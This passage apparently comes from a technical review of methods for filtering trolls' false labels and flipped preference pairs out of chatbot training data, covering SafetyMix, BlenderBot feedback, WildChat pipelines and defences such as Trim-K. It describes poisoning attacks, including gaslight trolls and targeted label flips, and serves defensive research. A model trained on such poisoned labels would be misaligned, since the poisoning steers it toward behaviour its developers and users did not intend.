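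These estimates assume that "bad" means mislabelled. That looks right, although Ju and colleagues' term "troll utterances" could also mean every message from a troll, including those with correct labels. Half of all messages would then be bad, and PURR's scores against lazy trolls (39% precision and 96% recall) would imply that it removed 123% of the data, which is impossible. The estimates are still approximate, because they combine precision and recall figures that were each averaged over several runs.

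PURR caught 95% of the false labels (its recall), but it discarded almost three quarters of the data to do so, including more than half of the correct labels. Its precision was 52%, not far above the baseline of 40%.

Judging by recall divided by precision, PURR seems to have removed more examples than any other filter against standard, master and lazy trolls, and fewer than any other against safe, unsafe and gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues' remark that PURR removes fewer examples therefore seems true for only half the troll types. PURR's settings may explain the difference, because its weight α and its threshold both need tuning. Ilagan points out that this tuning also needs a validation set.

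The amount of contamination doesn't fully explain the error rates. PURR left a cleaner dataset than per-user plus per-example removal, but its classifier made more errors (15%, compared with 12%). Having fewer correct labels may have raised PURR's error rate, or five runs may have been too few to measure a three-point difference.

### A better detector with a worse classifier

Against standard trolls, per-user removal had higher precision than per-example removal (67% compared with 57%) and slightly higher recall (69% compared with 68%). It should therefore have left about the same number of false labels and more correct ones. But its classifier had a higher error rate, 23% compared with 19%.

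Ju and colleagues call per-user removal "quite extreme" because it discards the good labels of part-time trolls along with the bad ones. Those losses can't explain this result, because precision already includes them, and per-user removal seems to have lost about 27 correct labels, compared with about 41 for per-example removal.

Another possible explanation is that the two filters left different false labels behind, though this is conjecture. Per-example removal keeps a label only if it matches a model's prediction, so the false labels it misses tend to be plausible. If per-user removal misses a troll, it keeps that troll's whole record, including blatant insults labelled "safe". These labels could hurt performance more on a test set of standard messages. The improvement from 23% to 12% when Ju and colleagues added the per-example step fits this idea, but recall also rose from 69% to 83%,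 so some improvement would be expected anyway.

The results for safe trolls suggest a further cause. Per-user removal probably left little except the helpers' messages. It caught 95% of the false labels, but the error rate fell only from 21% to 20%. If half the training messages were unsafe, a filter that discarded every safe troll's messages and kept every helper's would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Ju and colleagues report similar scores, 48% and 95% for safe trolls and 52% and 95% for unsafe trolls. If only 10% of the training messages had been unsafe, as in the pool, the precision against safe trolls could not have come near 48%, so the training samples were probably about half unsafe.

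When the trolls are gaslight trolls, oracle removal leaves about 100 messages from helpers, and a classifier trained on them had an error rate of 5%. A classifier trained on similar data should also do well, so an error rate of 20% suggests that the problem was outside the training set.

The 24 validation messages may explain why adding the per-example step improved the classifier against every type of troll, even where recall barely changed. Trolls labelled some of these messages too, and Ju and colleagues used them both to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. Ju and colleagues describe how per-example removal cleans the validation labels, but not how per-user removal does. With about ten messages per user, 24 messages would amount to only two or three users' records, so a filter that judges whole records would have little data to work with. A researcher could test this conjecture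 by repeating the experiment with correct validation labels, like Ilagan's.

### Gaslight trolls

Gaslight trolls send only subtle insults and label all of them "safe". The helpers in the same experiment send standard messages with correct labels. As a result, every subtle insult in the training data is labeled "safe" and every standard insult is labeled "unsafe". A model can learn both patterns without contradiction, much as it could learn that insults about one housing estate are safe. Its predictions will therefore often match the withheld labels from gaslight trolls.

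This explains why per-example removal caught only 12% of the false labels. Its precision was 29%, below the baseline of 50%. The filter raised the share of false labels in the data from 50% to about 55%, and the classifier's error rate rose from 21% to 31%. PURR's detection scores were even lower, and the classifier's error rate with it was 30%. In both cases, the detection scores correctly indicated that filtering would do harm.

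Per-example removal also discarded about 29 of the helpers' 100 labels. If these were mostly "unsafe" labels, the classifier lost many of its only correct examples of unsafe messages. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen with a toy dataset split 90/10 between two classes. Each class had five wrong labels, but the ten labels that the detector rated least trustworthy all belonged to the smaller class. After the researchers calibrated the model, adjusting its probabilities to match how often its predictions were right, the detector flagged examples from both classes. Chibane and colleagues warn that a small class might disappear from the filtered data. Ju and colleagues trained on batches with roughly equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which compensates for a shortage of one label but can't restore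 the variety of the lost messages.

Against gaslight trolls, per-user removal had a precision of 100% and a recall of 63%, so it removed about 63 of the 100 false labels and none of the correct ones. This should have reduced contamination from 50% to 27%, but the error rate rose from 21% to 38%, the worst result in the benchmark.

The loss of a class can't explain this, because the filter removed none of the helpers' labels. Removing some of them seems to have helped. Per-user plus per-example removal had the same recall but a precision of only 68%, so it discarded about 30 correct labels and caught no more false ones. Yet its error rate was ten points lower, at 28%.

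The validation set may again be responsible, though this is also conjecture. Without a filter, the classifier can learn to call standard insults unsafe and subtle ones safe. This fits both the training and validation labels, and it adds few errors on the test set, which has no adversarial messages. Once the filter has removed most of the subtle insults from the training data, the classifier is more likely to recognise the remaining ones as unsafe. But if the trolls' validation messages are still labelled "safe", this improvement counts as a mistake. Training would then stop when the classifier calls too many messages safe. If six of ten runs ended with a classifier that called everything safe, a 50% error rate, and the other four had a 20% error rate, the average would be 38%.

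The detection scores are also hard to reconcile. Both filters rely on withheld predictions. According to the per-example scores, these predictions conflicted with about 29% of the helpers' labels but only 12% of the trolls'. A filter that removes the users with the most disagreements should therefore have removed helpers first, yet per-user removal reportedly removed no helpers. The runs or settings may have differed greatly, so the 100% precision is weak evidence that per-user removal can identify gaslight trolls.

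The error rate of 21% without a filter probably also understates the harm these trolls do, because they teach the classifier that subtle insults are safe, while the test set contains only standard messages. A chatbot trained this way might handle swearing well and still let subtle insults through.

### Other data and a control with random removal

Better detection scores do not always lead to a better trained model in other kinds of data either. Li and colleagues compared two filters on image datasets with wrong labels. Of the examples that their own filter removed, 94% had wrong labels, compared with 85% for confident learning. Models trained on the filtered data were about equally accurate, at 90.2% and 90.3%. Confident learning removed up to 2.8 times as many examples, which probably made up for its lower precision. A third filter removed the examples with the highest loss, and it removed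 exactly as many as Li and colleagues' filter. Its precision was 75%, and it led to an accuracy of 85.8%. When these two filters removed the same number of examples, the more precise one therefore led to the more accurate model.

*Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (2026) reports that filtering helped or harmed depending on how many labels were wrong. The labels mark joint positions in photographs of people, and the researchers shifted some at random. The table shows the filter's F₁ and the accuracy score of a model trained with and without filtering (higher is better).

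| Wrong labels | Filter's F₁ | Score without filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.633 | 0.601 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.544 | 0.618 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.542 | 0.599 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.522 | 0.573 |

When 10% of the labels were wrong, the filter discarded too many correct ones, because it sorts examples into two groups and tends to make the groups similar in size. The researchers conclude that detection performance alone is "not a sufficient indicator of training utility". The other rows also support this, since F₁ rose steadily from 20% to 40% wrong labels while the benefit of filtering shrank from 0.074 to 0.051.

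A filter can choose what to remove better than chance and still make the model worse. In *Data filtering methods for training language models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) ran confident learning on 8,524 Russian sentences labeled as linguistically acceptable or unacceptable. It removed 1,567 sentences, 1,289 of them from the smaller "unacceptable" class. The classifier's F₁, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.664 to 0.626. Removing the same number of sentences at random lowered it further, to 0.610.

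Filtering did help on a smaller dataset of 2,337 sentence pairs, where confident learning removed 35% of the examples. F₁ rose from 0.644 to 0.658, while removing the same number of examples at random reduced it to 0.523. The gain of 0.014 over training on all the data is small for a test set of about 290 pairs and one run per condition. The gain of 0.135 over random removal is more convincing. A filter's measured benefit can therefore depend heavily on the baseline.

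SafetyMix has no such control with random removal, so one can't tell how much of PURR's 15% error rate against standard trolls came from the false labels it missed and how much from training on about 54 messages instead of 200. Ilagan points out that a poor result may also be due to the classifier or difficult messages rather than the filter, and for that reason scored the inferred labels separately in the larger experiment.

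## Tests on real chatbot users

When the data comes from real users, researchers have to ask other people to judge it, and those people can also be wrong. The most direct tests of troll filters on real users come from conversations with BlenderBot 3.

### Finding bad messages in BlenderBot 3 conversations

Ju and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 527 messages that people had written in 81 conversations with the bot. Three crowdworkers answered the question "Is the last message a good response?" for each message, and the researchers treated the message as "troll-like" if the majority said no. To keep the crowdworkers careful, the researchers mixed in a conversation with known answers and discarded all work from anyone who failed it.

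The filters in this test used a ready-made safety classifier's scores instead of users' labels, so the test couldn't measure whether they find false labels. It compared the per-example filter with PURR, which also considers the user's other messages. PURR had the better precision-recall curve at several values of its weight α, so its advantage doesn't depend on one particular value. Ju and colleagues give the curves without numbers, so it's hard to say how large the advantage was.

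The question the crowdworkers answered covers much more than trolling, so someone who replies "ok" when the bot asks about their favourite film could count as troll-like. The crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages in this data bad. According to Shuster and colleagues, 42% of the bad messages were rude or inappropriate, 35% were off topic or ignored the bot, and 21% were nonsensical or incorrect. Even a perfect detector of rude or inappropriate messages would therefore have a recall of only 42%.

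This may be why PURR did better. If people who insult the bot also tend to ignore its questions, their insults make their polite but useless messages more suspicious, and a safety classifier alone can't recognise those messages. Xu and colleagues found support for this in a larger sample from the same bot, where people ignored the bot's last message 14.4% of the time in conversations with many unsafe messages and 9.1% of the time in others.

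PURR's result is therefore decent evidence that a user's record helps to find uncooperative people. Finding them is useful if a model will imitate the human side of the conversation, but the result doesn't show that their thumbs-ups are false. The sample is also small, and each conversation had about six or seven messages, so a few very hostile users could account for much of the difference. Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered conversations.

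### Hostile users who give honest feedback

Xu and colleagues had much more data, including users' reactions to the bot's replies. They used it to build BlenderBot 3x, an updated version of the chatbot. They analyzed 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022.

Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the bot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. This made 60,128 conversations (26%) adversarial. They describe the split as "relatively arbitrary". A conversation of average length, about 23 messages, needs two flagged messages to pass the threshold, but one with fewer than 20 messages needs only one. With a threshold of 1%, 47% of conversations would be adversarial.

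Crowdworkers judged 75.4% of human messages good in standard conversations but only 45.5% in adversarial ones, where they judged 23.0% inappropriate. The quality of the bot's replies differed less, with 85.5% judged good in standard conversations and 77.2% in adversarial ones.

Crowdworkers also rated replies that users had liked or disliked, which gives a check on the users' feedback. The table shows the share of these replies that at least two of three crowdworkers judged good.

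| User's reaction to the reply | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Most likes from adversarial conversations were right. Crowdworkers disagreed with 19% of them, compared with 8% in standard conversations, but part of this gap exists because the bot's replies were worse overall in adversarial conversations. Compared with replies that got no feedback, liked replies were good 4.3 percentage points more often in adversarial conversations and 6.9 points more often in standard ones. A like from an adversarial conversation is therefore weaker evidence that a reply is good, but it is still evidence. If most of these users had been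 flipping their labels, the replies they liked would have been worse than average.

Suppose a developer discarded every like from an adversarial conversation, and the crowdworkers were always right. At Xu and colleagues' rates, 19% of the discarded likes would be bad (the filter's precision), and the filter would remove about 35% of all bad likes (its recall). The share of bad likes would fall only from 10.3% to 8.3%.

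The same rule would do worse than chance on dislikes. In this data, toxic talk was a weak sign of a false like but not of a false dislike. Across all four reasons, crowdworkers disagreed with about 45% of the dislikes from adversarial conversations and 50% of those from standard ones, so removing the adversarial dislikes would slightly raise the share of bad ones among the rest.

Users can disagree with crowdworkers without lying, and how often they disagree depends on how the researchers count the crowdworkers' votes. In an earlier test by Shuster and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. In Xu and colleagues' test, they agreed with about 90% of likes but only about half of dislikes. The earlier test counted a reply as disliked if even one crowdworker disliked it, while Xu and colleagues used the majority vote. If each crowdworker independently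 dislikes a good reply 10% of the time, at least one of three will dislike it 27% of the time, but at least two will do so only 3% of the time. The earlier test also used a smaller model and different conversations, so the voting rule may not explain the whole difference.

### Filtering feedback or buying labels

Xu and colleagues then tested whether filtering improves a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a response. They used per-user removal to filter 94,428 likes and dislikes from users. For comparison, they trained other reward models on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers.

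| Training labels | Accuracy on BlenderBot 3 messages | Accuracy on a separate safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Users' feedback, unfiltered | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' feedback, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered feedback | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Filtering raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while replacing the users' feedback with crowdworkers' labels raised it by 8.1. Chance may have contributed to the gain from filtering, which amounts to at most about 24 test examples. Xu and colleagues reserved 8% of the crowdworkers' labels for testing and used only examples on which all three annotators agreed, which leaves at most about 1,830. They do not report how many users the filter removed, or whether those users' labels were wrong, so its precision and recall are unknown.

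There are at least two likely reasons for the small gain. Only 19% of conversations contained any reaction, and those conversations averaged two or three reactions, so most users' records were probably too short to judge. Crowdworkers also disagreed with about half of the dislikes from standard conversations. If ordinary users often differ from crowdworkers about what makes a bad reply, removing a few unusual users can't reduce that disagreement much.

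Crowdworkers' labels were effective even in small numbers. A reward model trained on 1,931 of them reached 82.5% accuracy on the validation data, about the same as the one trained on roughly 80,000 user reactions after filtering. Each label typically combined three people's judgements, so the developer would have to pay for about 5,800 judgements. Adding users' feedback to the 1,931 labels raised accuracy to 83.8%. With 19,312 crowdworker labels, adding users' feedback made almost no difference (88.9% compared with 88.8%).

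However, the comparison favours the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers also wrote the test labels, and a model trained on crowdworkers' labels should be better at predicting them. Nearly a third of the messages they labelled for training were written by people, while users had rated only the bot's messages. If the test set had the same mix, it included messages written by people, and the reward model trained on users' feedback had no labelled examples of those. Crowdworkers also can't always know what the user wanted.

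Even so, a developer who can afford a few thousand careful labels should probably buy them before spending much effort on a filter. The developer can later use the same labels to estimate the filter's precision and recall, if they are drawn at random from both flagged and unflagged feedback. For safety, existing datasets may be more useful than new labels. When Xu and colleagues added public collections of safe and unsafe text to the training labels, accuracy on the safety test rose to 98.2%.

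They also found that relabelling the chatbot's replies with a reward model worked better than training the chatbot directly on users' feedback. They scored a small version of BlenderBot 3 by how much the wording of its replies overlapped with replies written by members of the lab. Training directly on users' likes and dislikes lowered the score from 16.5 to 15.2. When a reward model trained only on users' feedback relabelled all the bot's replies, the score instead rose slightly, to 16.8. It reached 17.5 when the reward model had also learned from crowdworkers and safety datasets. A reward model averages over many users' opinions, so relabelling can correct some individual mistakes without identifying who made them.

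The full-size BlenderBot 3x used this approach. Xu and colleagues also applied a user-level rule, which discarded replies labelled good if the user had produced unsafe messages in the conversation. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new model's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. No version was trained without the user-level rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed to this large improvement.

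### Learning from what users write next

More recent projects mostly learn from users' follow-up messages instead of buttons. They have to remove several kinds of unsuitable feedback, including false feedback.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in conversation logs. On 109 conversations in which the researchers had labelled every follow-up message, the model had 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall. These scores measure how well it tells feedback from ordinary messages, not whether the feedback was honest or correct.

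The researchers found that users' requests were slightly more toxic when praise followed them, and a manual check showed that people tended to praise the model for fulfilling improper requests. The researchers therefore used only complaints in their main experiments. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each criticised answer in light of the complaint, then trained a smaller model, Vicuna-7B, on the rewrites. On a benchmark of short questions, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 when trained on rewrites based on WildChat complaints, and 6.38 when trained on answers GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch to the same requests. On a benchmark of harder requests, using the complaints lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4.

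Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such mixed results partly reflect bad evaluation. They remove feedback that expresses a personal wish. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a developer shouldn't conclude that all pasta recipes should be vegan. Their filter, a language model, kept 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone. When a person checked 165 of its decisions, 86.1% were correct, 7.3% were wrong, and the rest concerned unfamiliar subjects. This check gives only the filter's overall accuracy, and the filter isn't designed to find lies.

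They then had models revise real answers with and without the feedback. The larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. But when only the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint, a language model judge preferred it just 34% of the time, so an automatic judge can miss the benefit of feedback. For real conversations, "resolved" means that the revision did what the user asked, so obeying a troll would also count as success. The automatic check for resolution also agreed poorly with human annotators on this data, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

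In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also have a model revise answers that users complained about, then train it to prefer the revision to the original. They first drop users with fewer than three conversations or more than 100, since very heavy use often comes from automated programs, and have a language model select users who give meaningful feedback. They then score each original answer and its revision with a reward model, and discard the pair if the revision scores lower. They also discard pairs whose original answer was very short or scored very badly, and pairs with a large difference in score, which they take as a sign of an unclear request.

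Filtering the revisions by quality made a large difference. It raised the gain from training from 2.5 to 23.4 points on an evaluation based on individual users, and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard benchmarks. Jin and colleagues don't measure the filter's precision or recall, so the discarded pairs may include plenty of good feedback. The filter also depends on a ready-made reward model, which developers typically train on large sets of human judgements. To some extent, then, this is another case in which paid labels make free feedback usable. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) instead uses a language model to discard meaningless feedback and turn the rest into explicit rules for revising the answer.

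In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) make the clearest attempt to correct unjustified feedback. They train a reward model on WildChat, using a language model to sort users' follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction. In a preliminary sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. They search the unclear messages for implicit approval and discard those that remain unclear. They also look for complaints about refusals, because a user may be angry that a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request. A language model found about 572 such complaints, and they corrected the labels, which changed about 0.3% of the 186,000 examples in the final dataset.

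The effect was much larger than a reader would expect from that number. On test pairs where the model should refuse, the corrected reward model chose the refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the correction. But on pairs where the request was harmless and the model should help, it chose the helpful response only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%. The correction taught the model to value refusals even for some harmless requests, which a developer would have missed by looking only at the first result.

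Peng and colleagues inspected a sample of 100 examples and saw little noise, but they don't report precision or recall for the correction. Their separate test set gives a rough idea of how many unsuitable complaints the pipeline leaves in. They started with about 1,000 examples, roughly half of them complaints, and two researchers removed complaints that only reflected personal preference. This left 948 examples, so perhaps one complaint in ten was unsuitable. The refusal check covers only complaints, so it would not catch a user who thanks the chatbot for a dangerous answer.

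None of these projects estimates how often each user gives false feedback, and WildChat would make that difficult. It identifies people only by a scrambled version of their IP address. In a version with 4.8 million conversations, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 addresses that looked shared or unusually busy, which accounted for 677,000 conversations. The remaining 1.8 million addresses had an average of 1.4 conversations each, so a filter based on users' records would have very little data on each user.

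## Filtering preference comparisons

Developers often ask people to choose the better of two responses instead of labelling one response good or bad. Each choice gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A flipped pair is one in which the rejected response is really the better one. In this invented example, a troll would choose response B:

| Prompt | Response A | Response B |
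|---|---|---|
| "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" | "A few days at most, if you cool it quickly." | "About two weeks, as long as it smells fine." |

The chatbot wrote both responses, and both are polite and relevant. The user only chose between them, so a toxicity classifier has nothing to flag. Flipping a pair's preference label changes neither text. A filter therefore has to judge which response is better, which here requires some knowledge of food safety. An attacker can also design poisoned pairs to pass that inspection. Some pairs have no correct answer, for example when the responses are equally good or both are harmful.

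### How models learn from pairs

A reward model gives each response a score *r*. The usual way to train one assumes that people prefer response *a* to response *b* with probability σ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Training then minimises

*L* = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at −0.5. The gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer A. If the user chose A, the loss is 0.13, and training barely changes the scores. If a troll chose B, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes A's score down and B's score up. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly, so the error reaches the chatbot indirectly.

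Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs. It uses the same loss but replaces the score of response *y* with

β·log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)),

where π(*y*) is the probability that the chatbot now gives to the response, π₀(*y*) is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant. A correct pair makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, and a flipped pair does the opposite.

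### Reward gaps, committees and judges

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared the main methods for finding flipped pairs. Each method can remove the pairs it flags or swap their two responses.

The reward-gap filter trains eight reward models on the dataset and averages their reward gaps, *r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected), for each pair. It then flags a fixed share of the pairs, those with the lowest average gaps. Since σ(gap) is the probability that a model assigns to the user's choice, the gap plays the same role as the trust score. But these models have already trained on the labels they are used to check. Training for only one pass limits memorisation, but it protects less than withholding the labels would.

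A committee of six ready-made reward models avoids this problem. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. The filter flags the pair if more than half the models vote against the label or, in a stricter version, if all six do. Like a ready-made safety classifier, the committee doesn't depend on helpers outnumbering trolls.

The third filter uses a language model, GPT-4o, to rate both responses from 1 to 10, and flags the pair if the rejected response gets the higher rating. Rating the 160,000 training pairs in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, cost about $350. Yeh and Li inspected pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed, and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality. If both were harmful, GPT-4o still had to pick one, so it kept about half of those pairs.

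### Removal against flipping

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 cleaning methods and four datasets. Besides the filters above, it includes five methods that use other signs of quality, such as prompt complexity. Yeh and Li trained the language model Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset, then scored its responses using a reward model from outside the committee. The table shows the average scores for the three main kinds of filter (higher is better).

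| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
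| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Majority voting with removal scored highest on every dataset, and it was the only one of the 13 methods that always beat no cleaning. Yeh and Li tested five methods with both removal and flipping, and removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons.

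Removing flagged pairs probably worked better than flipping their labels because many of the pairs had problems that flipping can't fix. Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. Some flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong. These are good reasons to prefer removal, but much of its benefit may come from discarding bad prompts, so the benchmark provides little evidence about trolls.

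Majority voting's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. A reward model graded the results, and it may score responses similarly to the reward models on the committee. When GPT-4o instead compared each model's responses with those of the model trained on uncleaned data, majority voting with removal came first only on HelpSteer2. With four other base models, it produced a higher average reward than no cleaning in 11 of 16 tests.

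The PKU-SafeRLHF results are also strange. The majority flags every pair that the unanimous committee flags. Removing the smaller, unanimous set lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the larger, majority set raised it to 8.48. Yeh and Li don't explain this, and a swing of that size suggests that something other than the number of wrong labels affected the scores.

### How much to remove

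Yeh and Li conclude that the best share to remove is between 20% and 30%, but their results only partly support this. The next table shows the average reward after reward-gap filtering at each rate.

| Share removed | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
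| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

On UltraFeedback, filtering lowered the reward at every removal rate, and removing more pairs lowered it further. The best rate was 30% on Anthropic-HH, 20% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li also varied the rate for a filter based on how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response, and 10% gave the highest reward on three of the four datasets.

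GPT-4o's comparisons fit the claim better, with five of eight series peaking at 20% or 30%. But these comparisons used only 200 prompts, and the reported rate combines wins and ties, so a rate above one half doesn't prove that cleaning helped. A developer should test several cleaning rates, including zero, rather than rely on this range.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four open preference datasets, including UltraFeedback. The labels it disagreed with aren't necessarily wrong, and they found that filtering on reward or prompt quality alone was insufficient. They used both to select pairs from five datasets, and the resulting mixture produced better models than the best single dataset while being 30% smaller. Part of that gain may come from combining sources.

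### Why nobody knows the recall

Yeh and Li acknowledge that they could not measure any method's recall or false-positive rate. Nobody has established the correct label for each pair in these datasets, so Yeh and Li could only evaluate the models trained on them.

Even the share of wrong labels is uncertain. For Anthropic-HH, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, puts it at 10–15%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time, and 50 crowdworkers in Wu's study agreed with the dataset's labels 56% of the time. A developer can estimate recall by having people check samples of flagged and unflagged pairs, but people disagree so often that the result would depend heavily on who checks them.

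Researchers can flip some pairs themselves so that they know which ones a filter should catch. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tests a training method that estimates the probability that each pair is flipped. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the average estimate was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. The AUROC was 0.731, where 0.5 is chance.

An AUROC of 0.731 may be quite good, because the original labels weren't all correct. On separate UltraFeedback pairs without added flips, 22.9% of the labels conflicted with an independent reward model's scores. If all of those labels were wrong and the test data had the same share of errors, even a perfect detector would flag only 77% of the flipped pairs, because flipping a wrong label makes it right. It would also flag 23% of the untouched pairs, so its AUROC would be 0.77. Some of the conflicting labels are surely correct, so the real ceiling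 is higher.

A model can improve without better detection. When *PLC-DPO* lengthened the warm-up at the start of training, the AUROC hardly changed (0.734), but the average score on three benchmarks rose from 71.0 to 73.6.

### Down-weighting doubtful pairs

Instead of removing pairs, RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, weights each label by the estimated probability that it is right. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, and η the estimated share of that annotator's labels that are correct. The weight is

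*w* = *p*η / (*p*η + (1 − *p*)(1 − η)),

and the loss becomes

*L* = −[*w*·log *p* + (1 − *w*)·log(1 − *p*)].

For an annotator with η = 0.9, a choice to which the model assigns a 20% probability gets a weight of 0.69. At 5%, the weight is 0.32, so the other response gets most of the weight in training. The method then updates η towards the average weight of the annotator's labels and repeats. If η falls to 0.5, *w* equals *p*, and that annotator's labels no longer change the model.

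Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with four training methods and two base models. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with a reference, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points. The training data did not identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all labels as one person's, and these gains can't come from distinguishing trolls from helpers. In a separate test with 227 identified annotators, the win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for one model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for the other.

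The gain depends on the settings. The largest improvement, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came with a starting value of 0.9 for η. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the same model reached only about 31%. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned base model may give wrong labels high confidence.

One value of η per annotator can't represent someone who lies only about certain subjects. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a flip probability for each pair from features such as response length. These estimates clearly separated flipped from unflipped pairs in a test where the researchers knew the true flip probabilities, but a troll could choose pairs by features that the model leaves out.

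### Trim-K

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proposed a defence called Trim-K in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It removes the *K* pairs that could do the most harm if someone had flipped their labels, without estimating whether any label is wrong.

The analysis uses a simplified chatbot that represents each response as a fixed list of numbers, ψ. Training changes only the weights that turn these numbers into probabilities. Let *v* = ψ(better) − ψ(worse), and let *q* be the probability the model gives the correct choice. The gradient, which determines how a pair changes the weights, is −β(1 − *q*)*v* for a correct pair and β*qv* for a flipped one. The difference is β*v*, whatever the value of *q*. The developer can therefore calculate a pair's influence, *s* = β‖*v*‖, before training and without knowing which response is better. Pairs of very different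 responses have more influence than pairs of nearly identical ones.

Suppose the dataset has *N* pairs, of which at most *K* are flipped. Let *S* be the total influence of the *K* removed pairs and δ the highest influence among the rest. Yang and colleagues prove that the average gradient after trimming differs from the average on the full, clean data by at most

(*K*δ + *S*)/*N* + *K*δ/(*N* − *K*).

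The first term limits the harm from losing good pairs, and the second limits the effect of any remaining flips. With *N* = 1,000, *K* = 100, *S* = 120 and δ = 0.9, the bound is 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.31.

However, by the same reasoning, *K* flips can change the average gradient by at most *S*/*N* when training on everything, or 0.12 in this example. The bound for Trim-K contains *S*/*N* plus two other terms, so it can never be smaller than the bound without trimming. It therefore limits the harm but doesn't guarantee that trimming helps. Trimming can still help in practice, because losing good pairs may do much less harm than the bound allows. The guarantee also requires *K* to be at least the true number of flips, and it doesn't cover real chatbots, in which training changes the representations too.

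Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on 160,000 pairs built from Reddit comments. They flipped 48,000 of the pairs (30%) and set *K* to the same number. The table shows how far each trained model's probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean data (lower is better). The targeted attack used flips chosen to push the model towards a particular behaviour.

| Method | Random flips | Most influential pairs flipped | Targeted attack |
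|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for moving far from the starting model | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction that assumes random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K's precision and recall were both about 30% for random flips, no better than chance, and 100% when the attacker flipped the most influential pairs.

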